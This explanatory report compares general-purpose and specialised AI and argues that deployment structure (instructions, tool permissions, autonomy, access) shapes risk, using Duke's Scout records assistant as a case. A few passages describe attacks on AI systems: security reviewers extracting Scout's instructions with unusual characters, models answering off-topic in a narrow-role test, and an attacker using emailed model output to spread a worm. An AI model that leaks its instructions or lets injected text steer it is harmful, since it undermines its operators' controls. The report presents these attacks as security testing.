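# General-purpose AI or specialised tools: how the structure of deployment shapes risk

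## What "general", "specialised" and "deployment structure" mean

A specialised AI system does one job or works in one field, such as scoring loan applications, reading chest X-rays or forecasting the weather. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task without being built separately for each, so the same model can draft a letter, debug a program or explain a lab result. ChatGPT and Claude run on general-purpose models. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies and public bodies mostly used specialised AI. Now they can rely on a few general models for almost everything, run many systems that each do one thing, or let general models operate specialised ones.

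The choice between general and specialised AI matters for safety because a model that can do almost anything can also do harm its operator never had in mind, while a system that can only score loans can do harm only by scoring them badly. But people use "specialised" loosely, for systems with very different abilities.

### How developers make each kind

A credit-scoring model is an example of a specialised system. To build one, the developer collects records of past loans, each with facts about the borrower (income, debts, missed payments) and a label, repaid or not repaid. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the developer then tests it on loans held back from training. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that developers build task-specific systems almost exclusively this way. The resulting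 model only maps facts about a borrower to a number, so a lender who also wants to screen tenants will usually build a second model from scratch.

A general-purpose model starts without any such job. For a language model, the developer hides words in a huge body of text and trains the model to predict them. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden words are the answers. To predict well across millions of subjects, the model has to form some internal representation of how words relate to each other, and that representation turns out to be useful for translating, summarising and programming too. This first, broad stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with advisers from more than 30 countries. The report puts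 the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

After that, adapting the model is comparatively cheap. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller set of examples, to improve its performance on a task or change how it behaves. Often a written request, called a prompt, is enough. A user can ask the same general model to assess a loan application and then to write a children's story.

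The line between general and specialised AI is blurry. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as their example of narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues list its third version under general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt such models to related problems, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind. Both descriptions are reasonable, since AlphaFold is broad within structural biology but useless outside it.

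It makes more sense to treat generality as a matter of degree, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) does. Its scale runs from mastery of a single task, to a family of related tasks, to several unrelated domains, to all the cognitive tasks people can do. The top of that scale is roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, for example, includes autonomy in his. The European Union's AI Act also has a legal definition of general-purpose models.

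### Four things that people call specialised

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to help its doctors understand patients' records. It could build one in four ways, and could truthfully call the result a specialised medical AI in each case.

The hospital could train a model from scratch for one task. It would label several years of old records by whether each patient came back within a month, then train the model to output the probability that a new patient will do so. The model can do nothing else. A doctor cannot ask it about drug interactions, for example, because there is nowhere to type the question. The model will still produce a number if it is given a corrupted record, which is a real but contained hazard.

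Or the hospital could start from a general model and fine-tune it on medicine. Google made its MedGemma models this way, by training its general Gemma 3 models further on medical text and images. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) includes a test of questions about synthetic patient records, which is close to what the hospital needs. The larger MedGemma model answered 86.3% correctly, and 93.6% after further training on questions of that type.

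Medical training erased little of the model's other abilities. On MMLU Pro, a hard exam across many academic subjects, the larger MedGemma scored 60.2% against 67.5% for the Gemma model of the same size, and on a multilingual exam the two were less than a point apart. A hospital that installs MedGemma therefore also gets most of the abilities of a general model. Wang and colleagues still count a fine-tuned general model as general-purpose. That seems right for questions of risk, since "specialised" here describes what the model is best at, not the limits of what it can do.

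In the third version, the hospital leaves the general model unchanged and has staff use it through a narrow product. Staff see a search box inside the records software, and standing instructions (the system prompt) define the model's task. Duke University's health system runs one such product, Scout, which is described in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Scout uses OpenAI's models to answer a clinician's questions about one patient's record, with a citation for every claim. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment.

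An episode from Scout's testing shows how this kind of narrowing works. In April 2026 clinicians noticed that Scout sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The errors looked plausible, and only people who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot them. Duke's team instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, first only in the task where the fault had appeared and eventually for every user. The underlying model can still do the arithmetic, but a sentence in its instructions tells it not to.

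So when its instructions fail to hold, this third assistant can do whatever the general model can do, including things outside its job. Users do ask such assistants about other subjects. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) reports that prostate cancer patients who tried MedEduChat, an educational chatbot linked to their hospital records, asked it questions beyond its intended subject. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) raises the case of a user who asks for a choice of treatment from a helper meant only for questions about software settings on a clinical research platform. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave models 21 narrow roles, including a medical scheduler, and found that many answered off-topic questions anyway, though the best commercial models of that year refused nearly all off-topic questions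 that weren't disguised.

The last way is to restrict permissions, where the hospital is concerned mainly with what the model can reach rather than what it might say. At Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-MCP*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to the records database through external tools that they wrote for the purpose. An external tool is software that a model can call, such as a search engine, a database or another AI model. The model requests a patient's lab results, for example, and the tool fetches them. The hospital decides which tools exist.

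An assistant can have separate tools for reading data and for changing it. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which presents a test for medical assistants, separates calls that retrieve information from calls that change the record, such as one that creates a medication order with a drug, dose and frequency. If a hospital provides the retrieval tools but withholds the ordering tool, the assistant can discuss any prescription but cannot order it.

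Real products mix these methods. Scout has narrow instructions and narrow permissions, with each task opening only one patient's record. Duke's security reviewers tested both in early 2026. They got Scout to reveal more of its instructions than its makers intended by substituting unusual characters. The team fixed this before the wider launch. The reviewers also tried but failed to pull data across from one patient to another. This is one review of one product, and leaking instructions is a smaller failure than breaking them. Still, the difference is what one would expect, because the surrounding software enforces permissions whatever the model outputs, while instructions work only if the model follows them.

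### Breadth, autonomy and competence

People also confuse "general" with "autonomous" and "powerful". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework treats performance, generality and autonomy as separate axes.

A chess engine that analyses positions is narrow and runs only when someone gives it a position, but it plays better than any human. A chatbot is broad and also runs only when prompted. A trading bot is as narrow as the chess engine but buys and sells all day without human approval. An AI agent is a model set up to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A general agent is both broad and autonomous, and might research a market, write the software for a product and email the suppliers.

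A system's competence is independent of how general or autonomous it is. A trading bot that loses money can be as narrow and as autonomous as one that makes money. In DeepMind's framework, "competent" means as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" means the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" the 99th. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as a virtuoso at that one game.

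Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four real systems from 0 to 5. They define "efficacy" as a system's power to change things in the world, which depends on both what the system can do and where it operates.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 |

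The two language models are old, and a current agent would surely score higher, but the scores still show that generality and autonomy can vary separately. The car is the most autonomous of the four systems yet narrower than either language model, and the two language models are equally general but differ in autonomy. Although AlphaGo resembles the passive chess engine, it scores 3 for autonomy because it plays a whole game without supervision. The same program would score lower if it only commented on positions that a person showed it.

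How autonomous a system is depends partly on how it is set up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can vary while capability stays the same. It illustrates this by taking one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, through five levels of autonomy, each of which gives the user a different role. The hospital could likewise have its assistant suggest a diagnosis for a doctor to review, or let it administer treatment through connected devices. The second arrangement is far more dangerous, even if the model's medical knowledge is the same.

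### Deployment structure

Users seldom interact with a model alone. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. In this report, deployment structure means the whole arrangement: which models are offered, to whom, with which tools and permissions, who runs them, and how they are connected. Four questions help describe it. Scout is a good case for applying them because Duke has published so much about it, including logs of 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months.

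A capability profile is the set of abilities in one version of a model. Scout's models can do far more than read charts, and their profile can change when a new version replaces the old one. This is one reason Duke keeps records that let it reassess saved prompts after a model change.

When several models work together, how they are connected matters too. A router chooses which model answers a given request. An orchestrator is a model or program that splits a job into parts and assigns them to other models or tools. Scout delegates record searches to a subordinate agent, and in May 2026 its developers found that if this agent failed halfway, Scout could in principle write an answer without any supporting evidence. Testing the language model by itself would not have exposed this fault. The developers moved the evidence check to just before Scout answers.

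An AI system's abilities also matter because of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the system than without it. In a randomised trial across seven specialties, the AI system Scout cut the time clinicians needed for a task by 37.6%, and their accuracy was no worse by the trial's standard. Safety researchers mostly use "uplift" when discussing harmful tasks, such as making a weapon.

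Deployment structure includes who can use a system's abilities. In July 2026 Duke opened Scout to 8,306 staff accounts but required each user to take a course of about 11 minutes first. Some AI developers restrict whole models more strictly, releasing them only to users they have vetted, a practice called trusted access. Open-weight models, such as MedGemma, are the least restricted, because anyone can download their learned parameters and run them. A hospital may add careful instructions to MedGemma, but a stranger who downloads the same model gets it without them.

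Another question is what the system can act on. Scout works on one record at a time, keeps no memory between tasks and returns written text. If the same models were connected to a tool for ordering drugs, the answer to this question would change completely, but the answer to the first would stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the general point that the profile of an agent built on one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its tools and surroundings.

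Deployment structure also includes who can see what a system does and stop it. Duke logs every task with its user, patient record, response and citations. Clinicians can save a prompt for their own use without further approval, but a prompt for the whole health system has to pass a review. Of the 752 saved prompts in use by early August 2026, only two had passed that review. When an open-weight model runs on a private computer, perhaps nobody except the person running it can see what it does.

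### What will happen, and what ought to

The debate over general and specialised AI involves two arguments. The first is a forecast about whether most of the work will end up being done by a few general models, by specialised systems, or by networks of narrower agents that pass jobs to one another. The outcome depends on performance and cost, and the evidence so far is mixed. Kerry and Mishra observe that developers are building both narrower systems for particular fields and broader ones for general interaction. They also observe general tools taking over functions that used to need a specialised system, such as fraud detection and medical imaging, often as a front end to specialised models.

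The other argument is about what people should build and allow. Someone can expect general models to prevail and still wish that they wouldn't. Some people who think this way favour tool AI, meaning AI that stays an instrument under human control, but they disagree about whether a tool must be narrow, passive or both. The chess engine is both, so it counts as a tool under any of these definitions. The chatbot is only passive and the trading bot is only narrow, so whether each counts depends on the definition used.

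The forecast still matters for the proposal. If specialised systems would have done most of the work anyway, people would lose little under a rule that confines AI to them. But if general models turn out much better or much cheaper, people would have to give up a great deal to follow the rule, and every company and country would have a reason to break it.

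## The case that general models will do most of the work

People who expect a few general models to do most of the work give four reasons. Methods that can use more computing power keep beating systems built on hand-coded expertise. Skill learned in one field carries over to others. One expensive training run can serve thousands of uses. Real jobs are too varied and unpredictable for a system built around one task. Each reason applies well only to some kinds of work.

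### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and saw the same pattern several times. Researchers build what they know about a problem into a program. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and eventually a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs. Since computation keeps getting cheaper, a method that can use more of it keeps improving.

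The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search and self-play brought the same result in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3, without a human-written contest strategy, scored 395.64 on a programming olympiad where an earlier model with an elaborate hand-built strategy had scored 213.

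Sutton's essay is about general methods, although people often cite it as an argument for general models. A chess engine that searches deeply illustrates the lesson, yet it can only play chess. All of Sutton's examples are systems for a single task. Extending the lesson to general models requires a further assumption, that the best way to use a lot of computation is to train one model on everything. That has worked for language, where the most plentiful data cover every subject, but that doesn't mean it will work for protein structures or the weather. Even the olympiad result counts only against hand-written strategies, because the losing system was itself a general model with extra training in code.

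Sutton isn't sure that his lesson favours language models. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people use the essay to justify scaling them up. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the lesson. They use massive computation, but they also depend on a huge amount of human writing, and Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that such learning could start from a language model. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but in practice always has been.

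The olympiad result supports Patel's view, since o3's gains came from trial and error on top of a language model. But a computer can check a program or the result of a chess or Go game in moments, so developers can turn extra computation directly into extra practice. A hospital has to wait weeks to find out whether a discharge plan worked, and faster chips won't shorten the wait. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, identify the lack of reliable rewards outside maths and code as a main obstacle to training models more broadly. Benchmarks over-represent tasks that are easy to score, so success on them is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy than it looks.

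### Does skill carry over?

Transfer means that training on one task improves performance on another. If transfer is strong enough, a model trained on everything will outperform specialised models even in their own fields. It would beat a tax-law model at tax law, for example, because of the reading, arithmetic and logic it learned from other tasks.

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) gave a general robot-control model further practice, in simulation, at picking up household objects. After practice on a single task, the model got worse at picking up objects it hadn't practised on. When the practice covered up to 144 tasks, success with new objects rose by as much as 39 percentage points. Training on spatulas seemed to help with forks and knives, which need a similar grasp. But the method that gave the best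 results overall left the robot much worse at picking up wine bottles than before. Models that had practised only one task also stayed slightly ahead at that task.

Language models are uneven too. Cheng and colleagues trained models on six fields separately. Performance in maths, code and science improved even when the training examples came from other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables improved meaningfully only when models trained on examples from the same field. This is probably because pretraining data contain plenty of the first group and little of the second, so models have less existing ability in the second for further training to draw out. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also reports that maths improved with every kind of training, while logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on their own kind of problem.

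Training a model in one field can also make it worse in another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The paper's explanation is that this sort of training changes which strategies a model tends to choose.

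Suppose that on a certain kind of problem a model picks strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Maths training rewards A and B but never C. In the paper's idealised version, C disappears and the other two keep their proportions, so A rises to 50/80, or 62.5%, and B to 37.5%. The model would then be more likely to choose correctly on a new task that needs A, but would never choose correctly on one that needs C. Whether maths training helps with contract law therefore depends on which strategies the two subjects share and how often the model used each strategy before the training.

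Transfer should be weakest where the data look least like text. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a very large scientific model with a component built for time series, such as long runs of instrument readings. On one time-series task it scored 88.3, while the best ordinary language model in the comparison scored 17.9. In *OmniAct* (2026), a very small robot controller, with 400 million parameters, outperformed the general model GPT-6 Astra at operating simulated robots that were new to it. But Intern-S1-Pro is a broad model with an extra part, and OmniAct is a movement specialist that works across many robot bodies, so these results don't show that narrow systems win.

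Private data are a harder case. A turbine manufacturer may hold the only good records of how its turbines fail, and a general model can't have learned from records its developer never had. The results for logic and tables suggest, indirectly, that general training won't make up for the missing records. But the manufacturer could train a general model further on its records, which may work better than training a new model from scratch. Intern-S1-Pro beat a specialised biology model on 17 of 21 tasks after training on essentially the same biological data, although its greater size may explain much of the gap.

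*Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports a similar result. A general controller for 12 humanoid robots reached about 85% of the score of controllers built for each one. After further training on each robot, it beat them by about 10%. General training was therefore useful, but the best system for any given robot was the general controller after it had been specialised for that robot.

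### Specialists inside a general model

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives a different reply. It cites the No Free Lunch theorem and argues that a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry won't match a protein specialist unless it specialises internally. Many large language models do contain parts called "experts", but the name misleadingly suggests that these models are already teams of specialists.

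A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses all of the parameters in every layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one block in a layer with many smaller networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the steps:

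1. A small learned component, the router, gives every expert a score for the token.
2. The model converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
3. It keeps the few experts with the highest probabilities and skips the rest.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by probability.

If four experts get probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and the model keeps the top two, the output is 0.5 times the first expert's result plus 0.3 times the second's. Some models rescale these weights. The next such layer repeats the process with its own router and experts. These routers work inside one model, unlike the routers described earlier, which choose between whole models. This design saves computation because a model can have an enormous number of parameters but use perhaps 2–15% of them on any one token.

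Developers do not assign subjects such as medicine or law to particular experts. Without correction, the router tends to overuse a few experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. This penalty can spread the tokens of a single medical document across many experts. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped them by meaning. If an expert handled only one subject, all 20 features would fall into one group. In the two models tested, the average was about 11 groups, compared with about 17 for random assignment.

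There is some dispute about this. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts with precise jobs, including one that handles patent and legal citations. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined individual neurons within the experts and found a way to reconcile the two accounts. Sets of neurons do specialise by field, but they are spread across experts that each serve several fields.

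So a hospital can't simply extract a medical specialist from a general model. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried something close to that in *EMO*, keeping only the experts most relevant to a subject. A standard model lost about 10 percentage points on tests of that subject when it kept a quarter of its experts, and about 15 when it kept an eighth.

They then trained a model that would be easier to split into usable groups of experts. They restricted all tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts, perhaps 32 out of 128, which encouraged experts for related subjects to group together. This model lost only about 1 point when it kept only a quarter of its experts and 3 when it kept an eighth, and the complete version did about as well as the standard one. The model was small, with 14 billion parameters. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes another method, in which developers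 train an expert for each field separately, starting from the same general model, then combine them so that they can replace one without retraining the others.

So developers can build separable specialists, but only if they design for them. With a standard mixture-of-experts model, a company still sells, updates and controls access to a single general model, however much its parts specialise.

### One training run, many uses

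The economic argument is that a general model is very expensive to train, but its developer pays once and spreads the cost over every use. A developer who builds specialised models from scratch has to recover the cost of each one separately.

Suppose a general model costs $500 million to train, plus $20,000 to adapt and test for each job, while a tool specialised for one job costs $300,000. These figures are invented, though leading models do cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If the general model is used for N jobs, it costs $500 million/N + $20,000 per job.

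| Jobs served | General model, cost per job | Separate specialist, cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,020,000 | $300,000 |
| 1,000 | $520,000 | $300,000 |
| 10,000 | $70,000 | $300,000 |
| 100,000 | $25,000 | $300,000 |

The general model becomes cheaper at about 1,800 jobs, which is a small number for a model with millions of users. If specialised tools cost only $30,000 each, the break-even point rises to 50,000 jobs. A lender with tidy records of past loans may be able to get a tool at that price.

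Sharing is also imperfect in practice. Korniak and colleagues found that one training run covering 16 robot tasks needed 2.9 times fewer steps than 16 separate runs for similar gains. The shared run still needed as many steps as five or six single-task runs.

Sharing the cost of building a model matters less for a job with enormous volume, because running the model then costs more than building it. Suppose the general model costs 1 cent per request and the specialist a tenth of a cent. If 10,000 jobs share the general model, it starts with a $230,000 cost advantage on each job and loses it after about 26 million requests. A hospital's search tool might never reach that volume, while a card network that checks every payment for fraud would pass it quickly. Wang and colleagues also complain that a company that only wants help with code still has to load the whole model into memory.

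Specialised systems can also benefit from shared training costs. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model for one department pays nothing towards the original training. Shared cost is a strong reason for many systems to start from the same general model, but a weaker reason to expect one model to eventually cover all their uses.

### Jobs that mix tasks

An insurance claims handler might read a letter, look at photographs of a flooded kitchen, check the policy, work out a payment and write back. A company could build a specialised system for each step. But if the letter is in Portuguese, or mentions halfway down that the policyholder has died, none of those systems was designed to handle it, and the payment calculator has no way to detect the problem. A general model can read the whole file and has at least a chance of responding sensibly.

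Users keep finding jobs that the designers didn't list, even for narrow products. Patients asked the prostate cancer chatbot off-topic questions, for example. A general model can take on many such unplanned jobs without a new development project.

A system can take on an unforeseen case and still get it wrong. Duke's Scout added up doses incorrectly, and a system that stops and calls a person would have been safer there. Plenty of work is also regular enough that surprises are rare, or a business can make it so by requiring standard forms and sending unusual cases to staff. In the claims example, a general model could read the letter, identify the death and pass the payment to a dedicated calculator. The general model would then run the job, but specialised software would do a good part of the work.

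## The case that specialised systems will do most of the work

In the insurance example, a dedicated calculator works out the payment because it can do that one job more reliably than a general model. Some researchers think most AI should be specialised like the calculator. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, bases this argument on learning theory. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and is a prominent critic of the idea of AGI. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), relies more on security and engineering. Both groups expect specialised systems to perform better and also want people to prefer them.

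### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues think humans are a bad example of general intelligence, though many definitions of AGI use them as the model. People find walking easy and chess hard because their ancestors' survival depended on walking but not on chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he loses to programs that aren't especially hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. On this view, people think their intelligence is general because they don't notice all the things they can't do.

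Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence means acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis meant something weaker, based on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes posts in which Hassabis describes brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable. He also answered the chess example by saying that people evolved to hunt and gather, yet invented chess, science and the 747.

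Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, but argue that even if it is, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

That is true of every physical system, so if it settled the matter, nothing would be general and the word would be useless. Most people use "general" comparatively. A doctor who can also cook, drive and learn Portuguese is more general than a chess engine. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a defence of this everyday usage, which is that people infer general intelligence from behaviour and conversation, and credit each other with it on weaker evidence than current language models provide. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may not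 fit the human pattern, because it can be superhuman in some fields and worse than human in others.

Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, and that this follows from the No Free Lunch theorem, which LeCun's side also relies on. Much of this dispute is therefore about the meaning of the word "general". The forecast depends more on whether one system can be good at the many things people want done.

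### The No Free Lunch theorem

Roughly, the theorem is that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with an example about oatmeal. Someone eats a bowl on each of three mornings and predicts beforehand whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible histories. The table counts the wrong predictions made by three rules, each of which predicts T on the first day.

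| What happens | Always predict T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each of the 128 possible rules is right every time in one history, makes one error in three histories, makes two errors in another three, and is wrong every time in the last. No rule therefore does better on average than tossing a coin. This is because, whatever has happened so far, exactly half of the histories that remain possible have a tasty bowl next.

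The version for classification works the same way. A learner sees the correct labels for some items in a finite set, where each item belongs to one of two classes, and predicts the labels of the rest. Averaged over every possible labelling of the whole set, with each labelling counted equally, every learner's expected error on the remaining items is 1/2.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject definitions of AGI that require good performance on anything computable, and it does support them there. But they also use it to argue that specialised systems will win in practice, since a method does well by fitting its target problem. LeCun makes a similar argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika. He takes the theorems to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

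The practical argument is much weaker, because it depends on counting all problems equally, and a little regularity in the world is enough to make one rule better than another. Suppose the oatmeal comes from large bags, so its taste changes at most once in three days. That rules out TNT and NTN. Over the other six histories, "same as yesterday" averages about 1.17 errors, "always predict T" still averages 1.5, and "opposite of yesterday" averages 1.83.

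Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that giving every possibility equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the past then carries no information about the future. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years but is just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. A related theorem covers optimisation, the search for the best value of a function. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all methods perform equally well on a set of equally likely problems. Shuffling which outputs go with which inputs in any problem in the set must produce a problem that is also in the set. Real classes of problems are unlikely to meet this condition.

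David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, doesn't think all problems are equally likely either. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) treats the uniform average over problems as a mathematical tool. How well a method does depends on how closely it matches the problems it is used on. Showing that some problems are more common than others isn't enough to favour a given method, because the common ones might not suit it. If two cooks took turns making the oatmeal, for example, "opposite of yesterday" might be the best rule.

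A weaker result holds without any assumption about averages. For any method that learns from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another method does well. But people might never encounter that situation, so whether one method can serve most purposes is an empirical question about the problems they actually have.

### How much real problems have in common

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real problems have a lot in common, mainly because their data have low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. Random data can almost never be shortened this way, and the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter than a random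 string can produce it is at most about 1 in 500,000. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over problems with no pattern to learn, whereas real datasets compress well.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one kind of learner could exploit simple patterns in data from unrelated subjects. They took tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relationship, yet the networks predicted the labels well. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to the networks' bias towards simple patterns. GPT-3 had a similar bias. The probability it assigned to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it.

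Even if different problems need different learners, a program can choose between them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if it picked the best of 100 million candidates by testing them on 20,000 examples, there is a 99% probability that the chosen learner's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. The program and its candidates together would amount to one general learner.

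This answers the No Free Lunch argument well, but like Sutton's lesson, it supports general methods rather than general models. The photograph networks learned each table separately, so a developer could use the same method to build a thousand specialised tools.

### Spreading resources thinly

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favour specialisation. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy for learning among more and more tasks, each task's share shrinks towards zero. They add that organisms and companies face similar trade-offs, and that competition tends to eliminate those that are mediocre at what matters.

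The calculation assumes that the tasks share nothing. Suppose ten tasks each take 100 units of training, but 60 of those units cover a skill common to all ten, such as reading. Ten separate systems need 1,000 units in total, while a single system needs 60 + (10 × 40), or 460. These numbers are invented, but Korniak and colleagues measured a saving of this kind with their robot. The argument from limited resources is more convincing when tasks interfere with each other, as when maths training made language models worse at some other subjects.

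El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that Stein's paradox, a result in statistics, is an argument for generality. Someone estimating three or more quantities can reduce the total expected error by combining the data, even if the quantities are unrelated. They reply that combining data can take much more computation, and that it is risky if some of the data are private or malicious. Individual estimates can also get worse even though the total expected error falls, which a biologist who only cares about proteins may not accept.

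AlphaFold is the main real-world example in Goldfeder and colleagues. They accept Sutton's bitter lesson and expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build such a system, but they think the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. LeCun agrees that the protein models that work well today are specialised, but told Manyika that researchers hope for more generic ones. Goldfeder and colleagues' other example is planning, where the number of possibilities can grow too fast for any computer to check. An agent confined to a warehouse can ignore most of them, but a general agent could do the same once someone tells it that the job is in a warehouse.

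### Why machines needn't be all-rounders

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many kinds of task, however complicated it is inside. A company that only sells mortgages is specialised by this definition, even though it employs accountants and lawyers.

Repetitive factory work damaged people's health and felt meaningless, but proponents of specialised systems argue that this is no reason to avoid giving an algorithm narrow tasks. Companies have commercial reasons to broaden what they offer, since products that work together are worth more to customers. But customers who depend on one supplier are also exposed to the same failures. The intruders who broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023 targeted US institutions, but they may have put all of Microsoft's customers at risk.

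The case for specialised systems begins with security. Developers can protect private training data by adding random noise when they update a model, but they have to add it to every parameter, so larger models need more noise in total. They can look for malicious training examples by searching for outliers, but in a model with very many parameters even legitimate examples look unlike each other, so the malicious ones don't stand out. A model that accepts longer prompts also gives attackers more room to persuade it to break its rules.

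These are mostly problems with size, though, and a specialised system can be enormous. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves mention that a system that only recommends content may have trillions of parameters. On breadth, they argue that general training needs very mixed data, often from all over the web, in which harmful or private material is harder to find. This seems right, since a hospital has a much better chance of checking its own records than anyone has of checking the web.

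The engineering argument is stronger. Programmers divide complex software into modules with narrow, well-defined jobs so that they can test each one separately. SHA-256's only job is to turn any file into a short fingerprint, so cryptographers have been able to study it thoroughly, and a great deal of software relies on it. Once engineers know a module's job, they can also give it only the access it needs, which limits the damage if it fails.

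El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that a module with little access can still be dangerous. If another program emails a language model's output without checking it, an attacker can use the model to spread a worm. Limiting access also doesn't require a narrow model, since the hospital could withhold the ordering tool from a general one.

The economic argument for specialised systems uses two classic ideas, neither of which transfers easily to software. Adam Smith described a factory where dividing pin-making into 18 operations raised output. Smith's workers saved time by not switching between operations, but a general model loses little by switching. David Ricardo showed that a country that is worse at making everything can still gain by concentrating on what it does least badly and trading for the rest. His argument works because the weaker country's workers can't become the stronger country's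 workers. A chip, however, can run either a general or a specialised model, so its owner will run whichever does the job better for the money.

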